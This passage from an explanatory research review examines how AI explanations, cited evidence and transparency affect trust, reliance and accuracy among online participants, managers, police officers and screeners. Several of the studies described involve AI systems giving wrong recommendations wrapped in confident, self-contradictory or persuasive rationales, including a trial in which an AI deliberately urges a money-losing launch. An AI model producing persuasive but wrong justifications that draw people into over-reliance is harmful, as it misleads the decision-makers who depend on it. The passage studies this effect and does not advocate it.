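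Participants opened at least one source in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and 20% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may reflect how careful they were.

Contradictions within an explanation could also alert people to a wrong answer. In the Brazil example, the wrong explanation put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of roughly half, but concluded that the share was over two thirds. Participants still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 questions and were not randomly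 assigned, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

### Evidence and explanations together

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. For each of eight claims, 208 online participants saw an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two document excerpts that they could open in the same window. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. This time, 64% of participants opened both excerpts for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones.

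That is a much better record than in the experiment with Theta, but the evidence may not be the reason. Participants could choose "do more research" without penalty, and everyone had access to the evidence, so there was no comparison group without it. The researchers did randomly assign the explanations. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read what made it more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. But 83% of the third group opened all the evidence, against 55% and 57% of the groups with explanations, so some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the documents.

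Warren and colleagues also found that people who based more of their decisions on the evidence reported less trust in the AI (a correlation of −0.29), while those who used its explanations more reported more trust (0.26). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study and adds that participants followed the AI in 50% of the cases in which they reported using the evidence and in 64% of the others. Reading the evidence could have made them more sceptical or, as one participant explained, they could have read it because they already had doubts.

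The trust figures also conflict. Trust in the AI and following its recommendations had a correlation of 0.425 across all participants, but correlations between −0.17 and −0.35 within each of the three groups. The groups had nearly the same average trust and followed the AI about equally often, so these results cannot all be correct, and a sign may have been reversed. Until this is resolved, the reported direction of the links between trust and the use of evidence or explanations is less certain.

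*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets each claim in a language model's answer beside the supporting evidence from research papers. The study's 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that time pressure may have kept several participants from acting on their doubts.

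Giving people evidence they can check does seem to work differently from giving them reasons to read, but the randomised support comes mainly from Kim and colleagues' factual questions, which a source could settle. Chen and colleagues' hiring task had no such source. Participants could check the past decisions the AI cited, but the recommendation could still be wrong because of the personality score. To catch such an omission, a manager would need to compare the rationale with what they learned in the interview.

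## What meta-analyses find when the experiments are pooled

Many experiments on explanations are small and use a single task, so chance or the choice of task can affect their results. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much the effect varies between experiments. Because experiments score performance in different ways, researchers first convert each result to a common unit by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. They then average these effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

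The meaning of the average effect depends on the comparison group. Suppose people make 60% of decisions correctly alone, 66% with an AI's recommendation, and 67% with the recommendation and an explanation, and the standard deviation is 12 percentage points. Compared with no AI, the AI with explanations has an effect of 7/12, or 0.58 standard deviations, but most of that comes from the recommendation. Compared with the same AI without explanations, the effect is 1/12, or 0.08, which is the amount the explanation adds.

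### Explanations and accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made both comparisons, using 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between fixed options, for example when judging whether a hotel review was fake or a borrower would repay, and the outcome was the share of correct choices.

| Comparison | Participants | Effects pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
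|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 4,589 | 38 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 68 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With a standard deviation of 12 points, these effects would be gains of about 6 points from the recommendation and 1 point from the explanation.

Even the 1 point may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after assignment, and no analysis plan written in advance. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The gain over no AI was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, so it does not depend on weak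 studies in the same way.

The effect of adding explanations did not differ significantly by type. It averaged 0.11 for explanations that show how much each input counted, as SHAP charts do, 0.07 for those that show similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which state what change to the inputs would have reversed the recommendation. The last two estimates are imprecise, so one type could still be somewhat better than another. Haag did not include reasoning traces as a type.

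There is limited sign that the near-zero average hides large gains in some settings and large losses in others. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and the average without them was 0.10. However, overall accuracy can also hide opposite effects within a study. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, and accuracy rose by only 3 points.

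### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between an AI's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate in the abstract, but on the scale they use in the paper, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak. A correlation of 0.20 means differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

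The estimate is also less reliable than one would expect from 90 studies. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies, but they report that 30 of the 90 measured trust through interviews and observation. They give one correlation for all the studies, combining experiments that added explanations with surveys in which people rated both a system's explainability and their trust in it. People who like a system may rate it highly on both, even if the explanations didn't increase their trust.

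Explanations can increase managers' trust in an AI with almost no effect on the accuracy of their decisions. Suppose a manager disagrees with an AI about 20 candidates, and the AI is right about ten of them. After reading the AI's explanations, the manager trusts it more and accepts six more of its recommendations, three right and three wrong. The manager now relies on the AI more but makes the same number of correct decisions.

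Individual experiments also show that explanations can affect trust and accuracy differently. In one by Wang and Ding, summarised by Haag, participants predicted whether a product would sell more than 10,000 units. Explanations made them more accurate and more likely to agree with the AI, but did not raise the trust they reported. In another, by Ma and colleagues, explanations raised trust and perceived fairness, while their effect on accuracy depended on how they were generated.

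### Whether people improve on the AI

For a firm that could let the AI decide alone, the relevant comparison is between people working with an AI and whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes this comparison by pooling 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its results describe older systems.

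People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23). The loss was 0.27 in tasks that required choosing between options, as managers do when they rule on a recommendation. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19, but this could be due to chance because only 34 effects were available.

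The result also depended on who was better at the start. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
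| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, as AI gets better, managers will find it harder to improve on its recommendations, except where they have information the AI lacks.

Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore advise researchers to focus less on these features and more on dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts it does better than people. Only three of the experiments had tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

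### Learning from feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave people feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

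When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better (0.30). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. A person who sees the results might learn, for example, that the AI tends to be wrong when its explanation relies on a particular input.

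This hypothesis is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 effects, with an uncertainty range of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The pattern did persist when Berger and colleagues controlled for other study characteristics one at a time. But Marusich and colleagues told participants after every prediction whether it was right, and explanations written by a language model still did not improve accuracy.

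Feedback at work is also usually worse than in these experiments. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when results are noisy, as in Altintas and colleagues' bread-shop experiment, or late, as they often are in hiring.

### What trust questionnaires can predict

Trust ratings only weakly predict how people will behave, though researchers often use them for this purpose. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low".

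We can infer only a limited amount about behaviour from the correlation of 0.2 between explainability and trust. Suppose the correlation between trust and following AI recommendations is 0.4, which is probably generous. If explanations affect following only by raising trust, the correlation between explainability and following would be 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. Explanations could have a larger effect in another way, such as by making answers easier to check, but a trust questionnaire would not measure that effect.

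Even if trust ratings perfectly predicted how often people follow a system's recommendations, they would not show whether people follow the right ones. Two managers could both rate their trust in a system at 5 out of 7, while one overrides mostly its mistakes and the other overrides mostly its correct recommendations. Questionnaires are still useful for learning whether managers will accept a system or feel uneasy about one they have to use.

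### Repeated exposure

A manager may use the same system for thousands of decisions, and its effect can change along the way. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that a study could estimate. Suppose a bank randomly assigns loan officers to four groups and compares their accuracy on the 500th application:

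| Access to the AI | Correct on the 500th application |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time on this application | 78% |
| On every application so far, including this one | 74% |
| On every application until this one | 67% |

- The **immediate effect** is what the AI does for someone new to it: 78 − 70 = 8 points.
- The **habituation effect** is what changes because of earlier use: 74 − 78 = −4 points.
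- The **global effect** is the difference between always and never having the AI: 74 − 70 = 4 points, the sum of the first two.
- The **skilling effect** is what earlier use does to unaided decisions: 67 − 70 = −3 points. A negative figure means that people have lost skill.

In this example, a short experiment would find a gain of 8 points, twice the bank's long-run gain. A short experiment can also understate the long-run gain if people need time to learn how to use a system. A negative habituation effect may mean that officers have stopped checking the recommendations or that they have started ignoring them. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out which, because the two problems need different remedies.

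In one common design, decision-makers see the AI on randomly chosen cases and not on others. This can give a biased estimate of the global effect, because after a few cases nearly everyone has been exposed to the AI, so the cases without it no longer show how people would decide if they had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout and others never, while the rest gain or lose access at different times. This takes more people, because five time points give ten schedules and each needs at least one decision-maker.

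Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of changes in behaviour with repeated use. Their own paper uses theory and simulations, so it does not show how large these changes are in practice.

The same four comparisons would apply to explanations. Managers might read the first twenty rationales carefully and skip the rest, or they might gradually learn which rationales tend to accompany mistakes. An experiment with 30 decisions and no feedback probably wouldn't detect either pattern.

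### How few of the participants are managers

Haag's summaries of the pooled studies include one medical sample and mention no managers. Some tasks resemble a manager's work, such as predicting sales or loan repayment, but others involve identifying edible mushrooms, rotten strawberries or wild bee species. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments whose participants included doctors, students and crowd workers, and more than half of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed were medical.

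Raees and Papangelis found that participants did tasks unrelated to their expertise in about 45% of the papers reviewed, and that about a third of the papers used a simulated AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. This is only weak evidence that the results might apply to managers, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, systems and incentives, which could hide a real difference. Comparing doctors with crowd workers also cannot show how managers behave when they know the candidate, answer to a superior and have to work with whomever they hire.

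## Experiments with practising managers and officials

Some researchers have recruited practising executives, line managers, police officers and civil servants. Executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than they had made alone, and police officers put more trust in a system that agreed with them. Few of these experiments varied what participants learned about the system. In those that did, explanations at most raised trust and showed no sign of improving decisions.

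### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. They showed each participant a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and asked for a private forecast of the price one month later. They then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast. The table gives the results reported in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025).

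| Change from first to second forecast | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy | Worse | Better |
| Use of exact figures with decimals | More common | Less common |

The accuracy result depends on which way the share price moved. Suppose two executives both first forecast $140 and the price ends at $130. The ChatGPT user adds $5.11, which increases the error from $10 to $15.11, and the other executive subtracts $2.20, which reduces it to $7.80. If the price had ended at $150, the same changes would have made the ChatGPT user more accurate and the other less accurate. Everyone forecast the same share one month ahead, so their errors tended to be in the same direction. The experiment therefore provides much less evidence about accuracy than 300 forecasts of unrelated shares would.

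The rise in optimism is a firmer finding because it does not depend on what the market did next, but it may be specific to shares like Nvidia, whose price had climbed steeply. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on this history and encouraged executives to expect further gains. The version they used had no live market data, so a chatbot with access to current prices and news might give different advice.

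Parra-Moyano and colleagues treat forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is indirect, since an executive who adds 5% to a price of $118 gets $123.90 without necessarily feeling sure of it. However, the result is consistent with Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, in which access to a chatbot also raised confidence.

The experiment compares ChatGPT with discussion and had no group that reconsidered alone. The comparison is useful to a firm whose managers might ask a chatbot instead of holding a meeting, but less so if they would otherwise decide by themselves, because part of the gap between the groups comes from the benefit of talking to colleagues. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend getting the AI's assessment first and then holding a team debate, but none of their participants did both.

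The researchers also did not vary transparency. They think the detail and confidence of ChatGPT's answers impressed many executives, who gave its forecast more weight than their own judgement. Testing this would require another group that received the same forecast without the supporting detail. The peer groups' caution has several possible causes, including the range of views in the room and a wish not to look naive in front of colleagues.

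### Executives' attitudes to AI advice

Keding and Meissner (2021) also found executives receptive to AI in an older experiment, reported in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*. They gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development, and compared the effects of advice from an AI-based system and advice from people. The executives trusted the AI's advice more, and it had a more positive effect on their choices. They also thought the resulting decision was better, partly because they believed that using an AI made the process more structured.

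Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, but the comparison with human advice is evidence of algorithm appreciation. To establish overreliance, researchers would also have to show that the executives gave the AI's advice more weight than it deserved. A higher opinion of a decision doesn't show that the decision was better, and because the investment was hypothetical, there was no later result to check. Zara's country managers, by contrast, set prices in real shops, where the results could be checked.

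A more recent survey also found high self-reported trust in AI among senior staff. Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 American workers by Charter, a workplace research company. In critical decisions, 32.8% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees without a management role. Brian Elliott, one of the researchers, thinks executives are under pressure to answer many questions at once and AI lets them appear quick and confident without mastering the details. Employees may also be less willing to admit such trust if they expect supervisors to judge them for using AI.

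Managers who welcome AI advice may still want more say in a decision than the AI. In Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues' *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (2021), managers rated different ways of dividing the weight in a decision between a person and a machine. Acceptance rose with the human share up to about 70% and changed little beyond that. The ratings measure how acceptable managers find each division, but a fixed division would often produce poor decisions, as constant weights did in Balakrishnan and colleagues' demand forecasts.

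### Selective adherence

Another concern is that officials who make decisions about individual people may follow an algorithm only when its recommendation matches what they already believe. Researchers call this selective adherence. The belief may be a professional judgment about the case or a stereotype about the person's group.

If there are only two options, an official who follows the advice only when it matches their own view makes the same decisions they would have made without it, though the advice may make them more confident. Selective adherence based on a stereotype can do more harm. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 teachers from an ethnic minority and 10 from the majority. If an official accepts 8 of the wrong predictions about the minority and 5 of those about the majority, the final decisions are less accurate for the minority, even though the algorithm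 was equally inaccurate for both groups.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in experiments on how people use predictions of teachers' performance. In their first study, participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This comparison could not detect a tendency to defer too much to both sources.

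The next study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference, so replacing human advice with an algorithm did not remove the bias.

The participants in both studies were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm to help select whom to investigate and wrongly accused many parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Civil servants may also be less prone to this bias in general, and a single study conducted after the scandal cannot show which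 explanation is right. None of these studies tested whether giving participants reasons for the prediction would have changed the result.

### Police officers and explained recommendations

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, did vary the reasons given for the AI's recommendations. They recruited 124 Dutch police officers through local departments and gave each of them up to three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each one, the suspects had fled, and the officer had to choose between two places to go to help close off the area. A simulated AI, modelled on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. The officers found the scenarios fairly realistic.

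Interviews with other officers had established which location most police would favour. Robbers who attack cash machines, for example, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers would expect to find them near the motorway. The AI recommended either the expected location or the other one at random, and gave a reason in some cases. The reason for the motorway was that robbery suspects often flee that way, and the reason for the other location was that going there would stop the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

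After each scenario, officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the location officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| AI recommended the other location | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendation more than the unexpected one, by an estimated 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40, so the experiment does not establish that they had any effect. Nor did the effect of explanations differ significantly between the two kinds of recommendation, although the averages suggest that an explanation might help with unexpected ones, where there is more doubt to overcome.

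One possible reason is that the explanations contained little new information. An officer already knows that robbers use the motorway, and can see from the map that a location blocks the way to the next town. An explanation based on information the officer lacked, such as a traffic camera's recent sighting of the suspects' car, would better test whether explanations can change a professional's mind.

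Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not blindly trust AI and are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. But the officers' average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for unexpected recommendations. They trusted the AI somewhat less when it disagreed with common police practice, which is a much weaker reaction than rejecting its advice.

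The evidence about behaviour is also weaker than the evidence about trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but this link was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). For an officer with a 60% chance of following a recommendation, one more point of trust would correspond to a chance of about 66%. The extra trust in expected recommendations would therefore correspond to an increase of only about 2 percentage points. Officers probably chose the expected location more often than this increase suggests, but many would have chosen it without an AI. The experiment did not record which location they favoured before they saw the recommendation.

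Selten and colleagues could not tell whether officers were right to override a recommendation, because the invented suspects had no actual escape route. The researchers see the officers' attachment to their own judgment as a possible safeguard against faulty recommendations, but also as an obstacle when an AI could correct a human bias. Which of these matters more depends on how often officers are right when they disagree with the system, which the experiment did not measure.

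Another policing experiment did examine the quality of decisions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared how retired police officers and lay people used a system that predicts crime. Participants saw explanations as text, images or both. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the AI but did not lead to better decisions. No type of explanation helped participants match their trust to how trustworthy the system was.

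### Willingness to adopt AI at all

Managers also influence whether their teams use AI at all. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) tested how information about AI's effects changes managers' willingness to have their teams use it. The survey experiment included about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. All supervised at least one person, and they ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform that also supplies participants for many laboratory-style experiments, so the categories of practising managers and online participants can overlap.

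Each manager watched a randomly assigned video of about two minutes. One video summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive, and another summarised evidence that AI can replace them. The comparison video gave general facts about AI companies. Managers then rated how likely they were to adopt AI, argue for it at work, and hire or lay off staff, using five-point scales.

The video about job losses lowered managers' intentions to adopt or argue for AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the comparison group's average; with no effect, about half would have. Their staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations. So they planned less of both AI and staffing, and the fall was larger among those who had previously expected to hire. If they had simply learned that AI is a good substitute for staff, they should have wanted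 more AI and fewer people.

The video about productivity had no significant average effect, and Merritt and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Over 70% of the managers already had a positive view of AI before the experiment, and about three quarters had teams that used it at least weekly. The video did make managers more willing to argue for AI if their teams used it little or their executives supported it less.

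After the video about job losses, managers saw fewer benefits in AI and more risks. Merritt and colleagues estimate that these two changes contributed about equally to the fall in willingness to adopt it. That estimate is less certain than the overall effect because the researchers randomised the videos but not managers' beliefs. The experiment measured intentions minutes after a video, and a manager who feels uneasy about AI that day may still adopt it when a budget or a superior requires it.

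This kind of transparency concerns AI's effects on society, unlike the disclosures in the police experiment. A manager who reads about job losses learns nothing about whether a particular forecast is accurate. The result shows that information can substantially change managers' attitudes to AI, but it does not show that such managers would override more recommendations once their teams had the system.

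### Misleading advice after helpful advice

Managers who use an AI system often get good advice from it for weeks before it makes a serious mistake. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered a trial at the University of Stavanger to test whether that experience makes leaders more likely to follow bad advice. Participants worked through three business cases online. One group answered the first two alone, while the other received AI advice on them and could revise its answers. On the third case, both groups gave a first answer and then received advice.

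The AI's early advice was correct, and the AI explained its reasoning. In the first case, a seller suggested a price of $5.2 million for a warehouse, and the AI pointed out that recent sales implied about $4.44 million. In the second, a job candidate had passed a test that passes 95% of elite candidates and 5% of ordinary ones. Only 1% of candidates are elite, so among 1,000 candidates about 9.5 elite and 49.5 ordinary ones would pass. The AI therefore put the chance that this candidate was elite at 16%.

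In the third case, a company had spent $90 million on a language model and needed $10 million more to launch it, but a competitor's product was better and cheaper. The company could not recover the $90 million, so it should have considered only future costs and benefits, and forecasts implied that a launch would lose money. The AI still recommended launching to protect the investment. Its advice had the same orderly format as before, including a warning about a psychological bias and a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

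Rønning completed the trial, but the registry entry, updated on 6 November 2026, contains no results. The trial ended with 102 people with leadership experience, short of its target of at least 200. Of these, 53 had received the earlier advice and 49 had not. If half of those without earlier advice chose the launch, the trial would have a good chance of detecting only a difference of at least about 25 to 30 percentage points, so a null result would not rule out a considerable effect.

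Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to trust, because participants who received earlier advice might have learned to trust the AI but would also have had more practice in revising their answers to match its suggestions. Everyone receives the same explanation in the third case, so the trial cannot show whether a different level of transparency would help leaders notice the mistake.

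### What professional experience changes

The prior views that managers and officials form through experience can affect which recommendations they trust. Experience also affects who is more likely to be right when they disagree with the system. Suppose an AI is right about 75% of yes/no cases, an officer is right about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 45% of cases, and the officer is right in only a third of those, so the officer should usually defer to the AI. A more skilled officer, who is right 85% of the time, disagrees with the AI in about a third of cases and is right in about two thirds of those, so this officer should usually override it.

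A job title is a poor guide to which of these officers a manager resembles. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists and the national-security forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues were all professionals, and both groups would have done better to follow the algorithm more. Executives who forecast Nvidia's price know a lot about business, but that helps them little in predicting one share's price over one month.

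The results for the retired police officers also suggest that experience alone does not make explanations more useful. Having private information about the case probably matters more. Employers can find out which managers have useful knowledge to add by recording their decisions on some cases before they see the recommendations, then comparing the decisions and recommendations with the outcomes.

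## Field experiments on explanations and critical review inside organisations

Some researchers have tested explanations of AI recommendations in organisations' own decisions about stock, funding and loans. At a fashion company, staff followed a model less when they could see how it worked, and the company sold less as a result. At a competition for social ventures, written reasons made screeners follow an AI more without improving their choices. Loan officers did better when they could see what had driven an algorithm's recommendation, although they overrode it about as often as before.

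### Stock allocation at a fashion company

At Tapestry, the New York company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares how allocators used two statistical models that recommended these quantities. It measures reliance and decision quality, not stated trust.

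Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that half of the decisions came with recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. If a shop sold 10, 12 and 20 pairs of a shoe in those weeks and the weights were 20%, 30% and 50%, the model would recommend 2 + 3.6 + 10 = 15.6, or about 16 pairs. An allocator can see exactly how the model calculated that number.

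The other half came with recommendations from a machine-learning model that was much harder to understand. It used patterns in 16 weeks of sales, along with data on promotions and holidays.

Allocators accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model, at least when they felt very uncertain about demand. They also made better decisions with it. That model had more data and may simply have been better, so DeStefano and colleagues looked at situations in which the two models performed about equally well. Even there, the allocators who overruled the interpretable model caused more stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

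### Why allocators overruled the model they understood

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers) to find out why. They propose two reasons.

They call the first overconfident troubleshooting. When the interpretable model recommended a surprising number, allocators looked for the cause, made up a story connecting the inputs to the result, and adjusted the number to fit. An allocator who sees the recommendation of 16 pairs might decide that last week's 20 sales were a fluke and send 12. The story could be true, but a simple formula makes it easy to invent one for almost any number. The machine-learning model gave allocators no comparable formula to examine.

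This fits the theory that people override sound recommendations because they think they understand a system better than they do. In the bread-shop experiment by Altintas and colleagues, where every group received advice from the same AI, people also followed the AI less when they saw its full workings.

Some of Tapestry's allocators may also have had a good reason to intervene. The three-week average ignored promotions, so an allocator who knew about one had information that the interpretable model lacked and the machine-learning model might already have used. Such overrides should have improved results, but results got worse overall, so the harmful overrides must have outweighed them.

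The second reason is what DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. They could not judge the model themselves, so they took their colleagues' involvement as a sign that it worked. Telling people who checked a system is also a form of transparency, but it is only useful if those colleagues tested the model on real cases and could have rejected it.

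The two models therefore differed in their data, in who had helped to build them, and in how easy they were to understand. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed, and the researchers looked for reasons only after seeing the result. It also doesn't show that a firm should prefer a model its staff cannot understand. Allocators might have accepted an interpretable model just as readily if their colleagues had tested it, and a firm could try this fairly cheaply.

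### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve receives thousands of applications a year and rejects about half of them in a first screening. In an experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2024), 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge.

Only a minority of the 228 participants were experienced evaluators, although Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes them all that way. Twenty were MIT Solve staff and 52 were outside reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit.

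An entry had to meet five criteria. Three were largely factual: whether the venture had at least a prototype, whether it addressed the challenge's question, and whether it depended on technology. MIT Solve's screeners regarded the other two as matters of judgment: whether the application was complete and understandable, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each entry separately on each criterion, as a percentage, using examples of MIT Solve's decisions from the year before. The researchers counted any score below 75% as a failure because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. The AI recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries, while people working without it passed 68% of the entries they saw. The AI was strict partly because of the chosen threshold, and with a lower one it would have recommended rejecting fewer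 entries.

Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order:

- no recommendation from the AI
- a black-box recommendation to pass or fail the entry on each criterion
- the same recommendations, each with a written rationale of around 200 words

In every condition, screeners had the full application and a countdown of two and a half minutes for each one. Most people would need longer than that to read all five rationales, which total about 1,000 words, so anyone who read them closely had little time left for the application.

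The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's. The first column is the agreement that occurs when people cannot see the recommendation.

| What the AI recommended | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a criterion of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

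Most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Adding a rationale raised agreement by only 2 points overall, but by 12 points where the AI recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of judgment. These were also the cases where people working alone disagreed with the AI most. On factual criteria the rationale made no measurable difference, perhaps because screeners don't need to be persuaded of something they can look up, such as whether a venture has a prototype.

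The AI affected experts' and non-experts' rejections to a similar degree, whether or not it gave a rationale. This suggests that the effect in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, where a language model's reasons raised agreement among online participants, could also occur among people who evaluate real applications for an organisation.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When the AI gave reasons for rejecting an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to pass the entry anyway. The odds of passing it were 33% higher for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in clicks (one unit on the natural log scale). Those screeners may have been checking the AI's reasons against the application. But the researchers did not assign them to click more, and people who already doubt a recommendation tend to look for evidence against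 it.

### How the conclusions changed

Lane and colleagues have changed their interpretation of this experiment over time. The numbers of evaluators, entries and decisions stayed the same, so the changes come from new analysis rather than new participants.

The 2024 version mainly examined whether people followed the AI. It warned that rationales could lead to uncritical acceptance, but others read its results as favourable to rationales. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* called the AI with rationales particularly effective because people followed it more on subjective criteria, which treats reliance as if it were a benefit. Yet a supplementary analysis in the 2024 version, using outside judges' ratings, had already found that screeners chose better entries with bare recommendations than with rationales or without AI.

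The 2025 version of the paper, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, had a different emphasis and a new title, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. It reported that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. Screeners agreed with the AI more when its text was persuasive and when its reasons were consistent across the five criteria. Such consistency is weak evidence of accuracy when one model has written all five rationales.

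Wright reports that the 2026 version is even less favourable. Black-box recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales reduced productive overrides because people read them instead of checking the entry themselves. Four human experts set the standard for a correct decision, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the paper by the consultancy Okoone.

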